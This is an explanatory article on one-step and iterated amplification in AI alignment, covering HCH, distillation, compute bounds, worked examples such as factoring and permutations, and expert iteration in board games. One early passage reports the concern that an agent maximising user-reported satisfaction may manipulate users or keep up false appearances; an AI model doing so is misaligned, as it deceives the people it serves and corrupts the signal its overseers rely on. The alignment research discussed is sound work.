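# One-Step and Iterated Amplification: What an Agent Gains from Copies of Itself under Limited Compute

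## What do "one-step" and "iterated" amplification mean?

Amplification is a way of getting better answers from an agent by letting it consult copies of itself. Paul Christiano described the idea in a series of online posts in 2016. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In one-step amplification, the agent that receives a question can give parts of it to copies, and each copy must answer without consulting others. Iterated amplification repeats this step. Either the copies can consult further copies, or a new agent learns to give the amplified answers directly and then consults copies of itself.

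An agent, often called a "policy", is any system that maps an input, such as a question, to an output, such as an answer. It can be a person, a neural network or a short program. A copy is another run of the same agent, with the same abilities, which receives only what the caller sends it. Every run has a budget, which may limit time (fifteen minutes for a person, or a fixed number of steps for a program) or memory (a language model's maximum context length, which is how much text it can take in at once). Copies do not get larger budgets than the original, so any gain from amplification has to come from spreading the work over many small runs.

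### Why researchers want it

Much of the interest in amplification concerns training. A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for photographs. Neither source works for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because no single person can perform the task or understand enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Watching the economy for several years would give some indication of how well a policy worked, but too slowly for a system to learn much from it.

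Developers then tend to fall back on a proxy they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society well enough until an agent maximises it hard. The agent may then earn high ratings by manipulating its users or keeping up false appearances.

Amplification would build the missing signal out of human judgements about smaller tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short research announcement, illustrates this with network security. Someone who cannot secure a whole network can still split the job of defending some servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The same person can also do tiny instances of the job, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that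 people have both abilities. It is not obvious that they do for hard intellectual work, and the 2018 experiments do not settle this, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

Other researchers want the better answer itself, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Ought (2022), a non-profit that used such methods in its research assistant Elicit, was interested in process-based supervision, which means checking the steps a language model takes to reach an answer as well as the answer. On 6 October 2022, Ought released a software library for programs that combine many calls to a language model, with a tutorial called the Factored Cognition Primer.

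### The basic move

Christiano gave this example in October 2016. Someone asks an agent A whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A replies that it does not know. A person then has twenty seconds to give a better answer and may put questions to A. The person first asks how to measure solubility, and A says to measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, in two separate questions, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

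The overseer (H) is the human, or the program standing in for one, who splits a question and combines the answers. Splitting a question, called decomposition, means finding subquestions whose answers help to answer the original. Christiano writes A⁺ for the overseer and copies together.

A could already produce both figures, but in a single run it failed to identify them as the ones the question required and compare them. If A had been unable to say how much sugar dissolves, these three subquestions would not have helped the person. Their order also mattered, because the person used the answer about measurement to decide what to ask next.

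A⁺ also uses more resources than A, with three runs and twenty seconds of somebody's attention instead of one run. Christiano accepts this, since by a "better" agent he means one that gives better answers, and he expects to use a huge amount of computation to get it. Like A, A⁺ takes in a question and gives back an answer, so it is also an agent, and somebody can apply the same step to it again.

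Christiano and colleagues use a more explicit notation for the same operation. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the system made up of an overseer H and several copies of an agent X. To answer a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁, receives X's answer A₁ = X(Q₁), then asks Q₂, and so on. After a fixed number k of these exchanges, H writes the final answer.

### One recipe at several depths

In Ought's Primer, a language model does every job, including the overseer's. Ought's *Amplification*, which opens the chapter on the subject, describes amplification as the idea that agents can make "subcalls to copies of themselves" before they answer or decide. The chapter then builds this up in code.

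The program in Ought's *One-step amplification* first prompts the model for subquestions that would help answer the original question. Separate runs of the model then answer these in parallel, each seeing only its own subquestion. Finally, the program pastes the subquestions and their answers into a new prompt, labeled as background information, and one more run answers the original question. Unlike the person in the solubility example, the model cannot use one subanswer to choose the next subquestion.

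Ought's test question is what effect creatine has on cognition. The subquestions include what creatine is, what cognition is, and what side effects creatine has on cognition. The model answered the first by describing creatine as a compound that helps supply energy to cells, mainly in the muscles. Without subquestions, the model answered the test question by saying that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With the subquestions, it answered that the effect is mixed, since some studies found better memory and reaction time while others found no significant effect, and that the result may vary from person to person.

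The second answer is more cautious and covers more people, but it is hard to say more in its favor. Ought prints one answer for each setting and scores neither. No copy looked anything up, so every subanswer came from the same model that gave the first answer. None of the subanswers Ought prints mentions memory or reaction time, so the last run may well have added those findings itself.

To get from this program to the recursive one, Ought's *Recursive amplification* adds a single number, the depth, which counts the levels of delegation below the top agent. If M stands for one run of the model, the rule is:

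- answer(Q, 0) = M(Q)
- answer(Q, d) = M(Q, given each subquestion Qᵢ together with answer(Qᵢ, d − 1))

Depth 0 is the plain model, and depth 1 is the one-step recipe. At depth 2, the copy that receives "What is creatine?" gets answers to its own subquestions before it replies. If every split yields five subquestions, the program needs one answer at depth 0, six at depth 1 and 31 at depth 2, not counting the runs that write the subquestions.

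Ought points out limitations of the basic recipe and turns them into exercises for the reader. A copy is not given the larger question that its answer will serve. The depth is also fixed in advance, so at depth 2 the model splits "What is cognition?" whether or not the question needs splitting. One exercise is to let the model choose between answering and asking more subquestions, and then see what depth it reaches.

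### Three meanings of "iterated"

Deeper delegation, as in the Primer, happens while the system answers a single question. The model at the bottom of a depth-2 run is the same as the model at depth 0. It has learned nothing when the run ends, and the next question takes just as much compute.

Christiano and colleagues use "iterated amplification" to mean a training process. After the overseer and the copies have answered a batch of questions, the developers train an agent to give those answers directly, in one run and with no helpers, a step called distillation. One amplification step and one distillation make a round, and the next round starts with the agent that the last one produced. At first the agent answers at random, so the overseer in effect works alone, and the agent learns to give the answers the overseer can work out unaided. In the next round the overseer can build on those simple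 answers, and so on.

Delegation goes only one level deep in each round, because the overseer's helpers may not call helpers of their own. But if training went well, a helper in the tenth round has learned the results of the nine earlier rounds. With perfect distillation, each round after the first would add one level of depth without anyone running the deeper tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained agent may solve a task in a completely different way from the decomposition that produced its training data.

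The word also suggests the limit of the process, in which delegation has no last level. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a repost of a piece from January 2016, describes this limit. In its example, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

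HCH can't actually be run. Christiano offered it as the best definition he then had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and said that it had plenty of problems. Readers of the post soon asked where the recursion stops. One commenter replied that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion is infinite and nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler questions, the answers can be passed back up. When the recursion never ends, the definition doesn't determine a single set of answers. Another commenter worried that one of the permitted sets might contain an answer that brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. Christiano agreed that several solutions can exist in such cases and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

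HCH has infinitely many copies of a person, but each copy has limited time to think. Rafael Harth, commenting on the same post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time each copy has. Harth added that time spent waiting for an answer must not count toward a copy's limit. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which considers human workers with fifteen minutes each, explains that if waiting did count, the entire tree would have to finish within the top worker's fifteen minutes, and delegating would be pointless.

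One reader proposed a finite version with ten levels, in which each person has one day of thought and ten queries, and asked what such a tree could do. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages may contain pointers to stored data, as the variant called strong HCH allows. In weak HCH, people exchange only short plain text. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

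Authors use these terms differently. Ought uses "recursion" for deeper delegation and treats HCH as the case with no cap on the number of calls. It reserves "iteration" for a chain of workers, with no tree and no training. Each worker receives the question and the previous worker's partial answer, spends fifteen minutes improving that answer, and leaves notes for the next worker.

### HCH and a single amplification step

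Newcomers often confuse HCH with the amplification step used in training, since in both somebody asks helpers for answers. In HCH, Hugh's helpers are other Hughs, exactly as able as he is, and they may consult further Hughs. In an amplification step, the helpers are copies of the agent produced by the last round, and they answer without consulting anyone. The agent is far weaker than a person in the early rounds and, if the method works, stronger than a person in later ones.

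An HCH tree can be superhuman as a whole while every member stays human, whereas in training the members themselves improve. A single amplification step gives the overseer one level of help, and it approaches HCH only when repeated. If Hugh and his copies would finish a question within n levels of delegation, a tree of depth n with the same people and the same rules for messages gives exactly the same answer as HCH. If the question needs more levels, some copy at the bottom has to answer a question it would have preferred to split.

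## What can an agent gain from one round of help from its own copies?

With one round of help, an agent can put far more work into a question than its own budget allows, but it still has to write every subquestion and read every reply itself. A simple count shows how much this buys. Give every run a time budget of T steps, where one step is enough to read or write a symbol or to do one small operation. Sending a question takes at least one step, so the top agent can send at most T questions. Each copy then works for at most T steps on the question it receives. The whole system therefore does at most

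T + T × T = T + T²

steps of work. With T = 1,000, that comes to 1,001,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the agent alone.

No useful system gets close to this limit, because a one-symbol question can't express much. If writing a question and reading the reply takes c steps, the top agent can use at most T/c copies, and the bound falls to T + T²/c. An agent with 1,000 steps that writes ten-symbol questions and reads ten-symbol replies (c = 20) can use 50 copies, for 51,000 steps in all, but this leaves it no steps to think about the replies.

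Reading is the tighter constraint. One step of amplification multiplies the work behind an answer, but the top agent can still read only T symbols, even if it spends its whole run reading. Together the copies could write as many as T² symbols, so at T = 1,000 the top agent can read at most a thousandth of what they could write.

Much the same happens when the budget limits memory. Suppose a language model can hold 8,000 words and keeps half of that space for its own reasoning. The other half has room for 20 exchanges of 200 words, one with each of 20 copies. Together the copies can hold 160,000 words of notes and reasoning, 8,000 each, but the original model sees only the 4,000 words of exchanges.

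### A day's work for 25 people

Suppose a worker has eight hours to answer a question and may consult copies of herself, each of whom also has eight hours. Briefing a helper and reading the reply takes her ten minutes. If she spends four hours on this, she can use 24 helpers and still have four hours to decide how to split the question and work out the answer. Together, the 25 of them do 200 hours of work.

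She could spend the whole day delegating and get 48 helpers and 392 hours, but then she would have no time to plan how to split the work or to combine the results. She could also fit 48 helpers into the half day by cutting each exchange to five minutes, but then each helper would know less about what she wants, and she would learn less about what the helper found.

Two hundred hours of work from 25 people also differ in value from 200 hours from one person. Someone who works on a problem for five weeks remembers on the last day what she noticed on the first. Each helper starts from a few minutes' briefing and sees what the others are doing only if the worker passes it on.

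The count leaves out the time that the worker spends waiting. That is easy to arrange for a program, which can stop and resume, but awkward for a person. Ought considered three arrangements for real workers:

- The organisers stop the worker's clock while she waits. She can go on thinking in the meantime, which gives her more than her budget.
- They stop the clock and bring in a fresh worker when the reply arrives. The new worker has only the notes that the previous one left.
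- The worker writes a simple program in advance that combines the replies. She then can't react to anything unexpected in them.

Ought preferred handing over to a fresh worker. In the eight-hour example, the "worker" at the top would then be a chain of people, each doing a short part of the day.

### Hints and questions

*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a repost of the 2016 piece that contains the salt and sugar example, describes two simple ways to organise such help. Christiano calls the top agent the "leader".

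In his first scheme, the leader gets a hint. For each new input, the system starts a copy and asks it to think about the input and write something useful for the copy that will respond. It then deletes the first copy and gives the leader the input and the hint. Christiano hopes the pair will do better than a single agent because they have twice as long to think. He adds that even if the hint isn't very good, it doesn't seem hard to write one that is better than nothing. That seems right if the leader can recognise a bad hint, but a leader that can't may follow it and do worse than it would have alone.

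Hints help most when an idea is hard to find and easy to use. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 62,615,533, using only pencil, paper and a printed table of primes. The simplest method is to divide by every prime up to the square root. There are 999 of these, and only the last, 7,907, works. At two minutes per division, trying them in order would take about 33 hours. A hint naming 7,907 would let the leader finish with one division. But a helper and the leader can each try only 240 primes in eight hours, so together they can cover less than half the list.

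Christiano's second scheme lets the leader start as many helpers as it likes. The leader's special actions are to create a new agent with an ID number, copy an existing agent, and question any agent by its ID. The leader reads each reply before asking the next question, as in the solubility example, and gives its final response when it is ready. The hint scheme is the special case with one helper and one question. In both schemes only the leader may create helpers, so the depth is 1.

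The factoring problem is now easy. The worker gives each of 24 helpers a stretch of 42 primes, and each helper finishes in under an hour and a half. Twenty-three report finding no factor, and one reports 7,907.

Copying an agent can save the leader a good deal of time. Suppose the background to a question takes half an hour to explain, after which each subquestion takes three minutes to ask and have answered. The leader can brief one agent, copy it, and put a different subquestion to each copy, which leaves time for 70 helpers in half a day of delegation. This can't be done with people because, as Ought points out, a person's state of mind can't be stored and resumed several times. Ought suggests giving different people the same written record in the hope that they will think roughly alike, but each of them then has to use part of the available time to read it.

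### Tasks that fit into one step

Factoring by trial division suits one step almost perfectly. The pieces are independent, the questions are short, the replies are shorter, and the leader can check the one reply that matters. Many ordinary jobs have some of these features. A lawyer who wants to know whether any of 20 contracts contains a certain clause can send each contract to a different copy, if she can do so without reading it first. An engineer with 20 possible explanations for a fault can have a copy look into each. Comparing the explanations is harder than looking for a clause, because the engineer has to judge how convincing 20 short reports are, each from a copy that looked at only one explanation.

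The pieces don't have to be independent if the leader can carry the result of one to the next. When people calculate a comet's path by hand, each stage needs the result of the one before. But a helper can continue the calculation with little more than the comet's latest position and velocity, six numbers in all. The leader can pass these from one helper to the next and get 192 hours of sequential calculation from 24 people, still with only one level of delegation. The plan fails when each helper has to pass on something that doesn't fit in a short note, such as a feel for a large body of evidence.

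A copy can also give a second opinion. The leader may show it a draft answer and ask for objections, or ask it the original question without showing the draft. How much this adds depends on whether the copy makes different mistakes. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat its first answer if asked the same question. A person or a language model may answer differently each time, but copies share the same knowledge and gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two different experts.

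### Tasks too large for one step

If a subtask is too large for one copy, it stays unsolved, because the copy can't delegate any of it. Suppose the number to be factored is larger and needs 20,000 trial divisions. Each helper can do 240, and the worker can brief at most 48 helpers if she delegates all day. Together they can do only 11,520 divisions. The helpers could share the work further if they had helpers of their own, but depth 1 doesn't allow this.

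A leader may also be unable to combine the results into an answer, even when every copy finishes its part. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million elements. If messages must contain all their data, the list is too long to give to the first worker, because reading it at one element per second would take 278 hours.

Pointers remove that obstacle by letting a message refer to stored data without containing it. The worker can then tell each helper which stretch of the list to sort without looking at the elements herself. But after one round she has only separately sorted stretches, and merging them means going through the million elements again, which neither she nor any one helper can do in a day. Shorter replies don't help, because a summary of a sorted stretch leaves out most of what the merge needs.

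Written work has a similar problem. Twenty-four helpers can each draft a chapter of a report in a day, and the leader can paste the chapters together. But if chapter 3 contradicts chapter 17, someone has to read both to notice. The leader has only ten minutes for each helper, including the briefing, so she will mostly see summaries. She can ask another helper to compare two chapters, but there are 276 pairs, and she has time to ask about only a few.

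### Would one very large step be enough?

A sceptic argued in an online forum that a single amplification step should be enough if it is large enough. Enough intelligent people with unlimited time, the sceptic said, could solve pretty much anything that HCH could. Developers could therefore use one very large team and never repeat the process. The team might need only 100 or 1,000 members, because a few top researchers often account for much of the progress in a field. The sceptic also thought a single step would be more reliable, since errors can accumulate when each round of training builds on the last.

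Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's post, was also fairly optimistic that a human thinking for a long time could reach what people would now call superhuman performance. He added that amplification requires a stronger guarantee, because it has to reach this performance in a particular structured way.

Most of the power of the sceptic's team comes from its unlimited time. If the worker in the earlier example had 2,000 hours, about a working year, and again spent half of it on ten-minute exchanges, she could use 6,000 helpers, and the total would be about 12 million hours. Her own budget would be 250 times larger, but the total work would be about 60,000 times larger because it includes a T² term. So one step can go very far when T is large. But this example assumes an agent that can work sensibly for a year, and amplification is meant for agents that can't work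 sensibly for that long.

Another participant had made much the same point earlier in the exchange. Nobody has exact emulations of people to put in the team. Developers are more likely to have rough imitations that behave sensibly only briefly and in familiar situations, and the specific designs are meant to get something useful and safe out of these. The sceptic agreed that iteration could be valuable for especially limited or unreliable imitations, but argued that one step might still be enough for the rest.

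A team of 1,000 people would also probably no longer be taking a single step. If the worker spends half of an eight-hour day on delegation, she has about 14 seconds for each member. In practice the members would have to organise themselves, with some dividing up the work and others collecting the results. As soon as one helper gives part of a job to another, the system has a second level of delegation. The members could instead hold one big discussion with no hierarchy, but then each would have less than half a minute a day to read what each of the others had written.

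Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a step. Christiano defines it broadly. He supposes that one run of A takes a second and gives the amplified system a day, enough for 86,400 runs in sequence and more if some run in parallel. The process may create any number of agents. His third scheme, which he offers as an improvement on the leader who asks questions, lets every agent create its own helpers. A single amplification can therefore contain a deep tree of helpers, so one step can do a great deal under his definition. The bound of T + T² applies only when the top agent has the same budget as its copies and the copies may not delegate.

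The same confusion came up in a separate forum exchange. One person thought that a single amplification with infinite computing time, and unlimited ability to look things up, should be able to solve anything that the iterated process could. A defender of iterated amplification didn't expect one amplification, or a small number of them, to be enough, but said that many steps add only more computation and more data. The two were talking about different operations. The defender meant Amplify(X), which calls X a bounded number of times and so has to be repeated to get an arbitrarily long computation. The other person meant Amplify(X, n), which runs for time n, so that one can get a longer computation by choosing a larger n. They then agreed that they differed only in their use of words. On this account, repetition is only a way to reach a large amount of computation when each step can make a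 limited number of calls.

### Can the leader use what the team produces?

Even if a huge team finds the answer, the leader still has only T steps to read it. This limit doesn't matter for the factoring problem, because a team of any size can reply with one number, which the leader can check in two minutes.

Christiano gives a much harder case, in which people who have never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each of them has one day, which may not be long enough for anyone to understand the theory. With unlimited time, the team could study the subject and write the book, and the leader could pass on a pointer to the finished text. But she could not tell whether the book was good, and if she asked the team, she would have to take its word for that too. In another discussion, a critic argued more generally that someone who can't distinguish real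 expertise from prestigious fakery in a field probably can't tell who else can. If so, the leader would have the same problem choosing someone else to judge the book.

This objection is serious if the team is meant to let a person oversee the work, because a leader who can't follow the result provides little oversight. It is less serious if the members are trustworthy and somebody just wants a textbook, since the leader can then act as a messenger.

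### The cost of learning from a huge team

The sceptic anticipated that running such a team for every question might take too much computation. The suggested remedy was to train a second system to approximate the output of demanding computations. People who simulate gravity often treat a distant group of objects as one mass, because the details make little difference. The sceptic thought an AI might similarly predict what a group of people would conclude without simulating each member, and might leave out those who would contribute nothing.

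Physicists know in advance which details they can ignore, because an object's pull weakens with distance in a known way. Nobody has a rule like that for research teams, where a junior member's remark may turn out to be the important one. To predict who would contribute nothing, the system would already need a lot of information about the answer.

Training the second system would be distillation, so the sceptic's plan amounts to one complete round with a very large amplification step. As the sceptic acknowledged, a step that large means each training example takes a lot of work. If 1,000 researchers work for 2,000 hours each, one example takes two million hours. The eight-hour worker and her 24 helpers could produce 10,000 examples in the same number of hours, though of answers to much easier questions. The sceptic hoped that a model could learn the general skill of approximation from small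 computations. It might, but developers would then have to rely on it for exactly the computations that are too large to check often.

One participant in the exchange defended repetition for a different reason. If each step moves a model towards the same few end points, its starting point matters less, so poor initial data does less harm. In chess the direction of improvement is clear, since a better model wins more games. This participant admitted that the direction is much less clear for general intelligence, and suggested that thinking for longer and conferring with others might provide one. The sceptic accepted that iteration could have such advantages but still thought a single step might be more promising, though neither of them had experimental evidence.

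## What does repeating the step add?

Repeating the step, whether by deeper delegation or by rounds of training, lets far more copies contribute to an answer without giving any of them a larger budget.

### Helpers with helpers of their own

The worker in the eight-hour example spent half her day on ten-minute exchanges with 24 copies of herself, and the group did 200 hours of work. If each of those copies does the same with 24 more, the second level adds 24 × 24 = 576 workers, for a total of 601 workers and 4,808 hours. A third level adds another 13,824 workers.

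| Depth | Workers | Total hours | Hours of work behind each reply the top worker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | none |
| 1 | 25 | 200 | 8 |
| 2 | 601 | 4,808 | 200 |
| 3 | 14,425 | 115,400 | 4,808 |

The top worker's day is the same at depths 1, 2 and 3, but at depth 3 each reply comes from a group as large as the depth-2 tree.

The second level also removes a limit the worker met at depth 1. She had to test 20,000 primes as possible factors of a number, and the helpers she could brief in a full day could test only 11,520. Now she can give each of 24 helpers about 834 primes, and each helper can split these among four more people, who finish in about seven hours.

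The general bound follows in the same way. With a budget of T steps there can be at most T copies at the first level, T² at the second and Tᵈ at level d, and each copy works for at most T steps. The whole tree therefore does at most

T + T² + … + Tᵈ⁺¹

steps of work, or roughly Tᵈ⁺¹ when T is large. With T = 1,000, this is about a million steps at depth 1, a billion at depth 2 and a trillion at depth 3. If each exchange costs c steps, a copy can have only T/c helpers, and the largest term falls to T × (T/c)ᵈ. The twenty-step exchanges from the earlier example allow 50 helpers per copy, so the totals are about 2.6 million steps at depth 2 and 128 million at depth 3.

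Deeper delegation can make up for a short time budget, at least in total hours of work. The worker with a whole year could gather about 12 million hours with one level of delegation. Eight-hour workers pass that total at depth 5, with about 66 million hours, and none of them has to work sensibly for more than a day. But each worker knows no more than a person can learn in a day. Someone at the bottom of a deep tree starts from a ten-minute briefing by a person who also had only a ten-minute briefing, and so on up to the top.

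The elapsed time depends on the order of the questions. If every worker can send out all her questions at once, the depth-2 tree finishes within 24 hours, because the longest wait is for one worker at each level. If every question depends on the previous reply, only one person can work at a time, and the same tree takes about 200 days of round-the-clock work. In either case, the next question requires another 4,808 hours of work.

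### Training a helper on the group's answers

In the simplest case Ought described in a May 2018 talk, each worker has two helpers, so every further level roughly doubles the size of the tree. Labour can be saved by storing answers to reuse when a question recurs, or by having a model imitate what a worker does at a single step. Ought pointed out that neither is enough when the tree is exponentially large. If a model took over 90 per cent of the steps in a tree of 10³⁰ steps, people would still have to do 10²⁹ of them. To make such a tree feasible, a model has to replace whole branches at once.

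Distillation is meant to allow repeated amplification without enlarging the group. After one amplification step, the group has three members, and the developers train a model to give the group's answers. They then replace each helper with this model. The new group still has three members, but if the training worked, each of its two helpers answers as the earlier group would have. Each later round repeats this with the newest model as the helper.

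*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's proposal, gives the loop as one line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). One reader suggested that the amplified system should also become the overseer in the next round. Another replied that H is a human and stays the same in every round. Only the helpers improve, so a person in the tenth round has the same eight hours and the same skill at splitting questions as in the first.

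Christiano and colleagues write that in their version of the loop, "only a single step of decomposition is performed in each iteration". They used between 3 and 10 calls to the agent to produce each training answer, however large the tree the answer stood for.

Unlike the loop above, their version ran the steps in parallel, so the agent changed gradually rather than in distinct rounds. To save the overseer's time, they also trained a second model to predict how the overseer would split questions and combine replies, and this model produced most of the training answers. The second model learned from complete transcripts, including the subquestions, while the agent learned only from questions and final answers.

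The developers must also choose training questions that cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, because an agent can only help with a subquestion if it has learned to answer questions of that sort. In the 2018 experiments, the original questions already covered the subquestions. For a realistic task, Christiano and colleagues leave the designer to find a suitable range of questions.

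### Working one example by hand

One of the tasks from 2018 is small enough to follow on paper. A permutation σ is a fixed way of shuffling things. Suppose σ shuffles eight cards in numbered places, moving the card in place 1 to place 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. Then σᵏ(x) is the place where the card from place x ends up after k shuffles. Christiano and colleagues used up to 64 places and values of k up to 63.

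The overseer can look up the result of a single shuffle. For anything longer, it follows two rules:

- σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(1), the overseer first asks where a card in place 1 will be after six shuffles, and the answer is place 3. It then asks where a card in place 3 will be after six more, and the answer is place 5. Finally, it looks up one more shuffle, which moves the card from place 5 to place 8. The second question depends on the first answer, so the overseer can't ask both at once.

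In round 1 the agent knows nothing, but the overseer can answer questions about 2 or 3 shuffles without it, by looking up one shuffle at a time. The agent learns those answers, and in round 2 the overseer can use them to answer questions about 4 to 7 shuffles. The overseer still can't answer the question about 13, because that requires a helper that can handle 6, and the agent learns 6 only at the end of the round. Round 3 reaches 15 shuffles, round 4 reaches 31 and round 5 reaches 63. In general, round n reaches 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

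Without training, σ⁶³(x) takes 31 runs of the overseer: one for the original question, two for the questions about 31 shuffles, four for 15, eight for 7 and sixteen for 3. Together they look up 63 single shuffles, as many as one person would look up by following the card from place to place. The tree doesn't reduce the total work, but it divides it so that the overseer does at most three things in each run. Storing old answers would save little work, because questions at the same level usually start from different places.

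The agent from round 5 answers the same question in one run. An overseer with two calls to the agent from round 4 can also answer it, using three runs. If each round of training used 10,000 questions at three runs apiece, the five rounds would take 150,000 runs, not counting the computation used to fit the model. Each later answer saves 30 runs, so it would take 5,000 questions to make up for the runs used in training. For a tree this small, training reduces total computation only if people ask many questions, but for a much deeper tree, it may be the only way to get even one answer.

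Programmers have long solved problems of this kind by dynamic programming, which means solving the small cases first and storing the answers in a table to help solve the larger ones. For one shuffle of 64 places, a table for every k from 2 to 63 needs only 3,968 entries. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an analogue of dynamic programming with a neural network in place of the table. Training the network is harder than filling in a table for one shuffle, because the network receives a different shuffle each time and there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to shuffle 64 places. It has to learn a method that works for shuffles it has never seen.

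### Why rounds can stand in for levels

Christiano shows what repeated amplification produces by starting from an empty agent, ∅, which never gives a useful answer. He writes ∅⁺ for the result of amplifying it, and H for a person together with whatever tools the person has. Since ∅ is no help, ∅⁺ is just H working alone. The next agent, ∅⁺⁺, is H with helpers that behave like ∅⁺, so it is H consulting copies of H that work alone. In ∅⁺⁺⁺ the helpers have helpers, and so on. Once the definitions are written out, every agent in the sequence consists only of copies of H in some arrangement.

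To see that the match with the tree is exact, write Xₙ for the agent after n rounds and assume perfect distillation, so that training changes no answers. Then X₁(Q) is H's answer without help, and

Xₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q, given each subquestion Qᵢ together with Xₙ(Qᵢ)).

This is the rule for recursive delegation, with H in place of the language model and the round number in place of the depth. Both procedures start from H working alone, so Xₙ₊₁ gives the same answers as a tree of depth n.

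Whether k rounds match a tree of depth k or k − 1 depends on what the starting agent can already do. If it knows nothing, it only learns to imitate H in the first round, so k rounds match depth k − 1. In the card example, five rounds match a tree of depth 4. If the starting agent already imitates H perfectly, k rounds match depth k exactly. The main example in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a personal assistant, is close to this second case, because the starting agent has already learned to do the job nearly as well as H.

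The number of people the agent imitates grows very quickly as the step is repeated. One commenter on the post supposed that the first agent is a rock and that H always has two helpers. If the agent after n − 1 rounds imitates a group of N people, the next one imitates 1 + 2N, so the agent after n rounds imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people.

An alignment researcher used the same arithmetic to answer doubts about whether anyone could approximate an enormous tree. A tree of depth 99 in which everybody has two helpers contains about 10³⁰ people. Nobody could run it, but 99 rounds would be enough with perfect distillation. The researcher acknowledged that real distillation won't be perfect and guessed that the process might need 100 times the resources as a result, which would still be feasible. The calculation works only if the agent after round 99 can hold everything it needs to know within the same budget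 as the agent after round 1.

A tree of depth n gives HCH's answer to any question that Hugh and his copies would finish within n levels, so every agent from round n + 1 onwards gives that answer too. With more rounds, the agents match HCH on more questions, and in this sense the sequence tends to HCH.

If the chain of delegation for a question never ends, the agent's answers may not settle as the step is repeated. Suppose Hugh passes a certain question on unchanged and then replies with the opposite of what he hears. If the agent from one round answers yes, the next answers no, the one after that yes, and so on forever. Christiano therefore assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that the starting point loses its influence as the rounds go by. If Hugh reverses the reply only nine times in ten and otherwise repeats it, an agent that is certain to answer yes leads to one that answers yes 10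 per cent of the time, then 82 per cent, then 24, and so on, converging to 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

With a real learning algorithm, the sequence tends to something weaker than HCH. paulfchristiano defines HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable. In a comment, Rafael Harth described approaching such a system in stages. P first learns to predict what the person would say alone, then what the person would say after consulting the previous stage, and so on. Each stage needs its own training process, so developers can get closer to the limit but never complete the sequence.

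### When more rounds don't mean a deeper tree

The match depends on what happens inside the amplification step. If the overseer may ask only one helper one question, the rounds produce a chain. Starting from an imitation of H, 99 rounds then represent 100 people working eight hours each, or 800 hours in total, instead of 10³⁰ people. A chain can continue one calculation, but it can't branch to examine many possibilities.

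Some amplification steps have no helpers. Developers might instead give the agent more facts in each round. The agent may improve, but there is no tree and therefore no depth to measure. In an online forum, one participant had assumed that every form of amplification approximates HCH and so has a depth. Another replied that this holds only for the standard version, in which an overseer delegates to several helpers. In other versions, the result depends on the starting agent and on how well each step works.

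A step can also add several levels at once. If the overseer's helpers may have helpers, and only those at the third level are copies of the trained agent, each round adds three levels, and ten rounds add thirty. Developers can choose between a few rounds that each use a lot of compute and many rounds that each use little. With 24 helpers per person, each training answer takes 601 people and 13,824 calls to the agent in a three-level step, but one person and 24 calls in a one-level step. For each training question used per round, ten rounds of the larger step would need about 140,000 runs, counting both people and calls, while thirty rounds of the smaller step would need only 750. The larger step passes the answers through training fewer times, which may justify the extra runs if each training run loses something.

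### The same loop in board games

Game-playing programs used this kind of loop before anyone tried it on questions. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move immediately. The "expert" is a slow search that plays out many simulated games from the current position and explores promising moves further. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices, and the researchers then use it to guide the search, which makes the expert stronger.

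*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post from October 2017, compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 steps of search for each move and trained a network to predict the move that the search would select. The network guided the search, so a better network improved the search, and the program then trained the network to predict the improved search's moves. In this comparison, the search is the amplification step and training the network is distillation.

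An experiment by Anthony and colleagues helps to separate the value of repetition from that of extra computing time. They began with an unguided search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move, and trained a network on its choices in 400,000 positions. Without searching, the network was about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide a new search, which won 97 per cent of its games against the original. The guided search took about twice as long, but an unguided search with twice as many simulated games won only 56 per cent against the original.

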